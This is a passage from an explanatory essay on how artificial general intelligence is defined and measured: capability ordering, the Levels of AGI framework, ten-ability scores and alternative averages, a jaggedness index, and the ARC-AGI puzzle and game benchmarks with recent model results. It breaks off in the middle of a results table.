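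The last column shows how strongly failing the set suggests that a system failed any one test. The logical claim holds in every row, in the sense that failing the set doesn't by itself show which part the system failed. But if the tests are perfectly correlated, anyone who knows that can infer that the system failed all of them. If they are independent, there is still a 92% chance that the system passed any given test, so someone who took the overall failure as a sign of weakness on that test would usually be wrong. How strongly AI abilities correlate in practice has to be measured.

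Correlation also affects when we should expect AI to have matched humans on every task. Suppose AI is equally likely to match humans on each of two tasks in 2028 or in 2032, so the expected date for each is 2030. If the dates are independent, there is a three in four chance that the later one is 2032, and the expected date for matching humans on both is 2031. If the two dates always coincide, it is 2030.

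The order claim can hold even if abilities are strongly correlated, because abilities can rise together and still cross the human level years apart. In Moravec's landscape, a single water level determines which abilities machines have reached, so faster progress brings every date forward. The peaks still flood long after the lowlands because they are higher.

### Could the gap be short?

The order claim would be true but of little use if AI passed the human level on most tasks in March and on the rest in April. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner thinks big gaps are likely because current AI is so uneven. She recalls that it once seemed possible for AI to progress smoothly, say from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, in which case it might have met all the common definitions of AGI at roughly the same time. Instead, she points out, serious people declared AGI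 achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others put it a decade or more away. Some of them may be wrong. But if the April 2025 claim was correct by its own definition, and a definition that includes physical tasks remains unmet in December 2026, the gap between the two has already lasted more than a year and a half.

Gaps can also narrow. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, express a model's score on each task as the number of standard deviations above or below a human average. They work through two tasks for two generations of Google's Gemini:

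| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.99 above | 2.29 above |
| Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | 1.02 below | 0.47 above |
| Distance between the two | 3.01 | 1.82 |

The newer model scores above the human average on both tasks, and the gap between its two scores is about 40% smaller than the older model's. Morris and colleagues offer the figures as an illustration of their method, and two tasks can't establish a trend. The mathematics test also has a ceiling. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 out of 15, and even a perfect score would have been only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average. Once a strong ability reaches the top of its test, any measured improvement in a weaker one will narrow the gap, whether or not the weaker ability is really catching up.

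The logical claim doesn't depend on the length of the gap. The order claim holds as long as there is some gap, but it has less practical value if the gap is short. Toner's argument gives a reason to expect a gap of years for the stricter definitions.

### Would a general learner get there first?

The order claim assumes that developers collect abilities one at a time. They might do better to build a system that can learn anything and let it acquire the narrow skills. One reason to take this seriously is Muehlhauser's point that an AGI with near-perfect memory, faster thinking and no need for sleep could presumably train itself for a long list of jobs much faster than any person. In that case, generality would come before most of the superhuman skills.

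Drexler answers by separating learning from competence. An expert who took a drug that blocked the formation of long-term memories might still solve problems brilliantly. Drexler argues that even a fully general learning algorithm would make any particular skill possible but not guarantee it, because time, information and computing resources are limited. A general learner could therefore exist for years before learning everything on an evaluator's list.

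Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and argue that specialised systems will win. They appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning or optimization method works best for every problem. They reason that, with finite energy, a system that concentrates on a few tasks will outperform one that spreads itself over infinitely many. They also deny that humans are general. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, yet writing a program that plays much better isn't particularly difficult. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis have objected that the human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny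 fraction of all possible problems.

Both sides have a point, but the theorem has little bearing on the order claim because it concerns all possible problems, nearly all of which interest no one. The tasks on an evaluator's list share many skills, such as reading, arithmetic and planning, so a system that learns one task may learn the next more easily. General-purpose language models have done very well in mathematics, where a believer in specialisation might have expected a dedicated program to lead. But their abilities remain uneven, and even the best model is unreliable at controlling a simulated humanoid. So far, general training has quickly produced some superhuman skills without raising all the others to human level at the same time.

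The logical claim holds however "general" is defined, but the derivation depends on the definition. If generality means performing a range of tasks at a stated level, a system becomes fully general only when it reaches that level on the last task, however it learned. If it means the ability to learn new tasks, as Chollet uses the word, a system might acquire it before surpassing humans at many tasks, so the derivation doesn't apply.

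### Tasks that depend on other abilities

Some tasks may require breadth. The overview *Artificial general intelligence* describes "AI-complete" problems, an informal term for problems that people believe only an AGI could solve. The proposed examples are general computer vision, natural language understanding and dealing with unexpected circumstances in the real world. If a task really is AI-complete, AI can't match humans at it until it is fully general.

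Candidates for the label need careful checking. Drexler uses translation to show that a task can require broad knowledge without requiring broad abilities. A translator benefits from knowing some history, chemistry and psychology, but only has to turn one text into another, not run a laboratory. Language models now do many things that depend on understanding language while falling short of people elsewhere, so natural language understanding, at least in its everyday forms, is a doubtful example.

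A single weak ability can also make a system fail a task that needs several. Turing discussed a list of things people said machines would never do, including enjoying strawberries and cream. That inability sounds frivolous, Turing wrote, but it contributes to others, such as the difficulty of friendship between people and machines. Another example is the coffee test, one more of the proposed tests of AGI that Muehlhauser discusses. A robot must enter an ordinary American house, find the coffee machine and the coffee, work out what the buttons do and make a cup. A robot with superb vision and planning still fails if it can't grip the coffee tin.

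The date for a task of this kind is the date when AI masters the last ability the task needs. Suppose AI masters every ability in the five-task example by 2026 except one, which it masters in 2031, and three of the five tasks need that ability. The dates become 2022, 2024, 2031, 2031 and 2031. The median and the latest date are now both 2031, and AI goes from two out of five to five out of five in a single year. AI is never ahead of humans on most tasks but not all, so the order claim is false. The same happens if three of the tasks are AI-complete.

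The logical claim still holds, since the system may surpass humans on the two tasks that don't need the missing ability. But it is less reassuring to someone who wants a whole job done, because superhuman scores on separate tests of vision and planning don't show that a robot can make coffee.

Developers can sometimes work around a weak ability. Drexler expects broad systems to coordinate narrower ones, so that one component supplies what another lacks, and a person can also fill the gap. A model that can plan how to make coffee but can't grip the tin could direct a person to do it. Together they might make coffee years before any machine could do so alone, though this would not count towards a date for unaided AI. The order claim therefore depends on how many tasks require a missing ability that no other system or person can supply. If only a few do, those tasks delay full generality, and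 AI surpasses humans at most of the others first. If more than half do, AI can't surpass humans at most tasks until the same breakthrough provides that ability.

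## How do evaluators turn breadth into a score?

In the asymmetry objection, a system either passes or fails a test of generality, but evaluators often report a level or a percentage. To do this, they have to choose a list of tasks, a human baseline and a rule for combining the results. Four schemes published between 2023 and 2026 differ in these choices. The same ten scores can give an overall score of 57% or zero, depending only on the combining rule.

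### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework places each system in a grid. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and concluded that a useful one must cover both how well a system performs and how many tasks it can do. The grid's rows are levels of performance, and its columns are "narrow", for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and "general", for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills.

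| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
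| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

From level 2 upwards, the human baseline is adults who have the relevant skill, so an evaluator would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This sets a high standard in the general column. A Competent AGI would have to match a median translator at translation, a median programmer at programming, and so on through most of the list, which no individual person could do.

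A system earns a general rating by reaching that rating's performance level on "most" tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that models such as ChatGPT were competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated the models Emerging AGI. They did not settle which tasks to include or what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%, because people's abilities are also uneven and people still count as generally intelligent.

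A system's level can depend on the unspecified share of tasks that counts as "most." A hypothetical system might reach the 90th percentile on six out of ten tasks, fall between the 50th and the 90th on three, and reach the 20th on one. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means nine out of ten, the system is a Competent AGI, and if it means all ten, it is an Emerging AGI.

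Morris's writing supports more than one reading. The 2023 paper also says that to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Taken literally, that is close to a conjunctive test. In 2026, Morris and a different team described the level as a floor, meaning the system's level on the weakest of the abilities that count. A floor is stricter than "most", and it would keep the invented system at Emerging however much its other nine abilities improved.

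*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses definitions of AGI by how well they could settle a dispute, credits the framework with making generality an explicit dimension. It also finds that the framework does not fully specify how percentiles correspond to levels and has no procedure for choosing or revising benchmarks. Because of these gaps, two people who accept the framework could assign different levels to the same system.

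The framework's two columns are also coarse, since a program that plays one board game and a car that drives itself around a city both count as narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead propose five grades of generality, plus a zero for systems that can do nothing. A grade 1 system masters a single task and can't transfer its skill even to closely related ones. Grade 2 covers a set of related tasks, and grade 3 covers several domains that require different cognitive abilities. A grade 4 system operates successfully in most human cognitive domains, and a grade 5 system in all of them.

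Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at grade 1, Waymo's self-driving car at grade 2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at grade 3. The extra grades separate AlphaGo from the car, but their definitions don't specify how well a system must do to count as operating "successfully" in a domain. Grade 3 also covers anything from a handful of domains up to half of them, so two language models could differ greatly in breadth and still share a grade.

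### Ten abilities, ten points each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues express breadth as a percentage. They define AGI as an AI system with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. To identify those abilities, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition, on which most modern IQ tests are based. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The result is a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

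The scheme has ten broad abilities worth up to 10 points each, and the evaluator adds up the points. The scheme splits each ability's points among narrower abilities. General knowledge, for example, has 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history, and culture. GPT-5 lost one of those 10 points, in culture.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
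| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of words, most of them invented, in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
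| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Highlight every "x" in a passage | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The two models' scores are 30 points apart. Ten of those points come from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Three abilities did not improve.

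GPT-5's row is now out of date. In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models. The following month, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published by the AGI Society, a research association, points out that neither of them specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

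We can't estimate a newer model's score from how impressive its achievements are. The standard is a well-educated adult, so GPT-5 already scored 10 out of 10 in mathematics, and a model that proves theorems no mathematician could prove would get the same 10. The total score can rise only where GPT-5 lost points, and it lost the most in storing new memories.

*A Definition of AGI* specifies tasks with examples and lets graders use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the exam, and it keeps the definition from going out of date with any one benchmark. It also means two careful graders could give the same model different scores. The paper describes a score of 100% as mastery of every tested ability, which is more than a college degree guarantees, so many graduates would presumably score lower.

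### Would a different list give a different total?

Even with equal weights, an area counts for more when the list divides it into more abilities. Three of the ten abilities concern memory and one concerns mathematics, so memory accounts for 30% of the total and mathematics for 10%. The table shows how GPT-5's total changes with some other lists and weights that an evaluator might defend.

| Change | GPT-5's total |
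|---|---|
| As published | 57% |
| Merge the three memory abilities into one | 65% |
| Give double weight to mathematics and to reading and writing | 64% |
| Leave out speed | 60% |
| Add physical skill as an eleventh ability, with a score of zero | 52% |
| Give double weight to long-term memory storage and speed | 50% |

*A Definition of AGI* weights ten abilities equally to give priority to breadth, but acknowledges that other weightings could be reasonable. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten, so it scores at least as high under any set of weights. The choice of weights matters much more when one model is better at some abilities and worse at others, or when someone treats a score such as 50% as a milestone.

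The scheme deliberately omits physical skill because it is meant to measure the mind, not a machine's motors and sensors. The Levels framework likewise treats physical ability as adding to generality but not required for it. This fits a definition of AGI based on cognitive tasks, but either score would mislead a reader who thinks of AGI as able to do most human jobs. The zero in the table is also an assumption about GPT-5. GPT-6.2 Astra, which partially succeeded at controlling a simulated humanoid, would presumably earn some points for physical skill.

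A deeper objection is that human categories may not fit machines. The evidence for the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory comes from how abilities vary among people, and a machine's abilities may divide differently. For example, *A Definition of AGI* counts speed as one of its ten abilities, but Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. A faster data centre could raise a model's speed score without any change to the model.

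People read by sight or touch, but a language model receives text directly. Burnell and colleagues therefore list text perception separately, although humans have no exact equivalent. They also mention abilities that people lack, such as generating images directly or perceiving with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. A list drawn from human psychology can miss such abilities. *A Definition of AGI* gives up to 3 points for generating images and short videos, but none for LiDAR.

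The objection is weaker against the definition of AGI than against the word "intelligence". If AGI means matching a well-educated adult, an evaluator has to check what that adult can do, whether or not those abilities form natural groups in a machine. Inferring everyday performance from a test is more doubtful. A person who can repeat a list of words after a delay can usually also remember what a colleague said yesterday, but a machine might do one and not the other. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still need to establish how a weakness in each faculty affects real tasks.

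### GPT-5's zero for memory

GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10 on long-term memory storage, which is the ability to retain something new, such as a person's name, and recall it another day. Of the 10 points, 4 are for associations, 3 for the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall.

Users can work around this by pasting a whole set of documents into the model's context window, the text it can consider at one time, or by connecting the model to a search tool. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strong ability to cover for a missing one. Large context windows are expensive, and the researchers argue that they fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. They also count search as a contortion, since it can hide a model's failure to reliably recall facts from its training.

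Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools and modules. They argue that outsiders often can't separate a model from the software around it, and that a result for the model alone would not describe what people use. They acknowledge as a drawback that the same model would appear more intelligent with better software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. A tool can also defeat the purpose of a test. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches.

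A harness that saves notes and retrieves them the next day might deserve some points for memory storage or none, depending on what the evaluator wants to know. An employer who wants an assistant to remember a client's preferences has little reason to care where the memory is kept, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model itself can learn would exclude the notes. Each point awarded here changes an arithmetic mean by only one percentage point, while under some other averages the first point changes the overall score far more.

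### Which average?

The arithmetic mean lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that a high average can hide complete failure in one essential ability, and that general intelligence requires adequate competence in all of them.

The alternative is a family of averages called generalized means. If a system has scores s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1, its generalized mean with exponent p is

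Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, but its limit is the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.5, the geometric mean 0.3, the harmonic mean 0.18 and the minimum 0.1.

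For his coherence measure, Fourati takes the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1:

A = ½ ∫ Mₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1.

This gives GPT-5 about 24% and GPT-4 about 7%. Fourati used a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published figure. The same calculation on GPT-5's published scores gives about 23%. The table applies each average to those published scores, first unchanged and then with the memory storage score raised from 0 to 1 out of 10.

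| Average | Published row | Memory storage at 1 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 57% | 58% |
| Generalized mean with p = 0.5 | 49% | 54% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 49% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 37% |
| Minimum | 0% | 10% |
| Coherence measure | 23% | 48% |

The geometric mean of the published row is zero because one of the ten scores is zero. The extra point, out of a hundred, raises the product of the scores to about 0.00073 and its tenth root, the geometric mean, to 0.49. It also more than doubles the coherence measure.

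This sensitivity is partly intended. If a lack of memory really limits every other ability, the first sign of memory is important progress. *A Definition of AGI* makes a similar point about its own score. It compares intelligence to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, and gives the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, and so has a form of amnesia. If that system is perfect at the other nine abilities, its coherence score is about 38%, which conveys the problem much better than 90% does.

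But the geometric mean is also very sensitive to scores near zero, where tests are least precise. A zero can mean that a system lacks an ability entirely, or only that the easiest question was too hard for it. An evaluator could raise the geometric mean from 0% to 49% without any change in the model by adding one easier memory question or giving a single point for a harness that saves notes.

Fourati replaces a zero score with 0.000001 before averaging, which is why his geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16% instead of zero. That figure depends mostly on the substitute. On the published row, 0.000001 gives 15%, while 0.001 would give 31% and 0.000000001 would give 8%. The coherence measure is much less sensitive to the substitute, and would still be about 22% if the substitute approached zero. But it depends on the range of p, which is also a choice. Averaging from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1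 would give GPT-5 about 45%.

Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles. As evidence for the coherence measure, Fourati notes that 24% is closer to these results than 58% is. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to its 6% on a set of hard reasoning problems. This is weak support because the share of puzzles a model solves and an average over ten abilities are percentages of different things, and the scores would not have matched if the puzzles had been harder or easier. A better check would be whether the coherence measure predicts success at real work across many models.

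The same choice of average arises within each ability, because its score is itself a weighted sum. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and reasoning about what other people believe, half marks for induction, and zero for adapting to a rule it had to infer from feedback. *A Definition of AGI* adds these up to 7 out of 10. A weighted geometric mean gives 19% and an unweighted one gives 5%, again with the tiny number in place of zero. Fourati concludes that even the 24% is optimistic. One could equally conclude that a geometric mean exaggerates the importance of the small adaptation subtest, which is worth one point out of 100 in the original scheme.

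The right average depends on whether one ability can substitute for another in the work. A business that uses a model for unrelated jobs, such as translating letters and checking calculations, can use something else for the jobs the model does badly. Its total benefit is roughly the sum of the benefits from each job, so the arithmetic mean is suitable. A long project that needs reasoning, memory and vision together fails if any one is missing, so a stricter average describes it better. No average suits both cases, and Fourati recommends reporting the arithmetic mean alongside the coherence measure.

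### Measuring unevenness by itself

A system can score low on a stricter average because it is weak throughout or because it is very uneven, and the score doesn't show which. In their 2026 paper, Morris and colleagues measure unevenness separately with a jaggedness index.

1. For each task, subtract the human mean μ from the model's score x and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores vary. The result, z = (x − μ) / σ, is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average.
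2. Clip any z above C to C and any z below −C to −C. Morris and colleagues suggest C = 3. Without a limit, one vastly superhuman score would swamp all the others, and a task that no human can do might produce an infinite one.
3. Take the standard deviation of the clipped scores across the N tasks. In symbols, J = √((1/N) Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)²), where z′ᵢ is the clipped score on task i and z̄′ is the mean of the clipped scores.

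The worked example uses the two Gemini models and two benchmarks from the earlier comparison. The AIME is a mathematics competition marked out of 15. Human contestants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 13.20 gives z = (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 41% gives z = −1.02.

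| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: score, then z | 13.20, 1.99 | 14.25, 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning: score, then z | 41%, −1.02 | 75%, 0.47 |
| Mean of the two z-scores | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. That distance fell from 3.01 to 1.82, so the index fell from 1.50 to 0.91. Morris and colleagues call the newer model smoother.

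With so few tasks, adding one could reverse the result. Suppose both models also scored two standard deviations below the human average on another test. The older model's index would be 1.70 and the newer one's 1.76, so the newer model would be slightly more uneven. Its improvement at visual puzzles would have widened the gap between this unchanged weakness and the rest of its profile.

The example also mixes human baselines. The AIME average comes from strong young mathematicians, and Morris and colleagues call it an expert average, but the average for the visual puzzles is not an expert one. Most adults would score close to zero on the AIME. Compared with them, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would be 2.01 and 1.26. The index would still fall, but each model would look much more uneven.

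People also have uneven abilities, so they too can have an index above zero. If people's scores on the two tasks were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, about 7% of people would have a gap at least as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's 1.82 standard deviations. Only about 0.3% would have one as wide as the older model's 3.01. On these assumptions, Gemini 3 Pro's unevenness would be unusual for a person but within the human range, at least on these two tasks, which were chosen as an illustration.

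A low index doesn't show general ability, since a system that scored two standard deviations below the human average on every task would have an index of zero, the smoothest possible result. Clipping also hides differences at the top, because models 3 and 30 standard deviations above average receive the same score. Evaluators therefore need a measure of level alongside the index, such as the mean z-score or the floor. In the example, the mean rose from 0.49 to 1.38 and the floor from −1.02 to 0.47. These changes are more informative about Gemini's progress than the fall in the index.

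### Reporting the whole profile

*A Definition of AGI* warns that its total "could be misleading" and recommends publishing the ten scores with it. Burnell and colleagues propose a profile of percentiles with no total, to which readers can still apply whatever rule suits their purpose. A profile avoids the dispute over averages, but evaluators must still choose what to measure.

Morris and colleagues compare three kinds of list. The first covers cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning. There are only about ten to twenty of these, and they have decades of research behind them, but a user can't easily tell what a low score in one means for a particular job. The second covers practical skills such as coding and writing, which are easier to interpret but too numerous. One European classification has about 14,000, and any shorter selection is somewhat arbitrary. The third covers what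 people use AI for, which suits policymakers but changes as the technology spreads.

The floor also depends on how many entries the profile has. When there are only ten broad entries, one of them can hide a serious weakness. GPT-5, for example, scored 7 out of 10 for reasoning despite a zero for adaptation, which is part of reasoning. If the profile had thousands of entries, it would expose nearly every weakness, so almost any system or person would have a floor near zero.

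No one can yet reliably measure all ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues list. They report good benchmarks for some areas, including problem solving and knowledge of the world, but large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Many of the better benchmarks are also public, so models may have seen the answers in training. Burnell and colleagues plan to develop new tests with academic researchers, keep the questions private, and have an independent party check the results.

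## Can generality be tested with unfamiliar tasks?

Developers can train a system for each ability a test lists, so a score such as GPT-5's 57% doesn't show how well the system would handle new tasks. In 2019, Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, which requires tasks it could not have practised.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024 to run such tests, quotes the formal definition of intelligence: "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Priors are what a system knows before it starts, including anything its developers built in. Experience is the practice it gets. Generalization difficulty is how far a task differs from what the system has practised.

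Roughly, a system's credit for mastering a task is the task's generalization difficulty divided by the sum of the system's priors and experience. Suppose two programs master the same game, which has a difficulty of 10 in some unit. Both start with 2 units of priors, but the first needs 8 units of experience and the second needs 98. The first scores 10/10 = 1 and the second 10/100 = 0.1. They play equally well, but the first is ten times as intelligent by this measure, because the second program's developers used much more training data to produce the same skill.

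*On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Someone who needs a theorem proved has little reason to care how much training the prover had. Chollet's definition is more useful for predicting how a system will handle work its developers did not foresee.

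Nobody can calculate priors and experience for a language model trained on much of the internet, so a practical test has to control them by using puzzles that are new to every test-taker and need only knowledge nearly everyone has.

### Coloured grids

Chollet's first attempt was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rules draw on ideas children usually acquire before the age of four, such as objects and simple counting. Two people tried the private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%.

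Machines did much worse on them. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models did better on most other tests, but they stayed weak at this one until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the same format but used more complicated rules. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the original, and the best entry in that year's competition solved 24%.

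Top scores on both tests are now close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition, in which the winning programs are open source and run offline. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25% and won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize (EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026).

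High scores on these puzzles may partly reflect preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its third test, explains how a developer could prepare a model without seeing the private puzzles. The model invents similar puzzles, solves them and checks the solutions, and the developer then trains it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, little about the format would be new to the model. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of plain numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colours the test assigns to these numbers, but the prompt didn't mention them. The model had evidently seen ARC puzzles in training, although this doesn't show how much they raised its score.

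### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The prompt tells the model only that it is playing a game and should win. The model has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win.

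In one game, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. In another, pieces move as mirror images of each other. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes succeeds, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They checked that two games were different by looking for a single program that could solve both. If that program was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

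ARC Prize also changed how much it publishes. Only 25 games are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", which means ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models over the internet and accepts a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are for the competition, and very few people have access to them.

The score depends on the number of actions a player takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model completes it in a actions, then, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out,

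level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A model gets zero for a level it doesn't complete. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The total score is the average over all games.

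For example, in a game with five levels and a baseline of 10 actions on each, a model might complete the first two levels in 10 actions each and the next two in 20 each, then fail the last. Its score would be (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 32%, although it finished four of the five levels.

The squared ratio is meant to penalize blind searching, which had worked well in a 2025 preview of the test. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that learned nothing in advance. It kept a map of every position it had reached and explored the moves it hadn't tried. Although it could only explore grids, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six preview games, far more than agents using the leading language models of the time, which were much more general.

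### Could people do it?

ARC Prize recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions in San Francisco and let them play each game once. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. On that basis, ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the test.

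That figure describes the group, and no single person achieved it. In the 25 public games, participants finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. People can also solve every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle as a group, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that ARC Prize elsewhere gives average human performance as 60%. ARC Prize doesn't make clear which puzzles that average covers.

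The baseline for each level of ARC-AGI-3 is the median number of actions among only the people who completed that level, so a model is compared with the typical successful player. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but switched to the median because luck could decide who came second. In *momom2's shortform*, the LessWrong writer momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the choice of statistic produced the result. momom2 objects that the rules guarantee a high human score, penalize performance below it and hide performance above it.

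The criticism of the 100% human baseline is fair. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. But the early models would have looked almost as bad against a 48% baseline, so the choice of baseline can't explain their failure.

### From 0.43% to 100%

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, at 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%. A player would score about the same by completing only the first level of every six-level game, which serves as a tutorial, and taking three times as many actions as the baseline.

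ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning records to find out why the models failed. In the paint game, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out how to turn the container by its fourth move and saw the paint by its sixth, but never combined the two into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook one unfamiliar game for Breakout. In another game, Opus finished the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, kept it in the second level and never recovered.

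GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, scored 7.8%. It could seldom get far in games that members of the public learn in a few minutes. Yet it had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in graph theory that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The conjecture states that if removing any single link would never split a network apart, one can choose a collection of loops that passes through every link exactly twice.

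Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, where it has to write notes to keep a thought for later. It scored 99.9% in a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests. The table shows results on the semi-private games, with the later standard-harness scores from Faisal.

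| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
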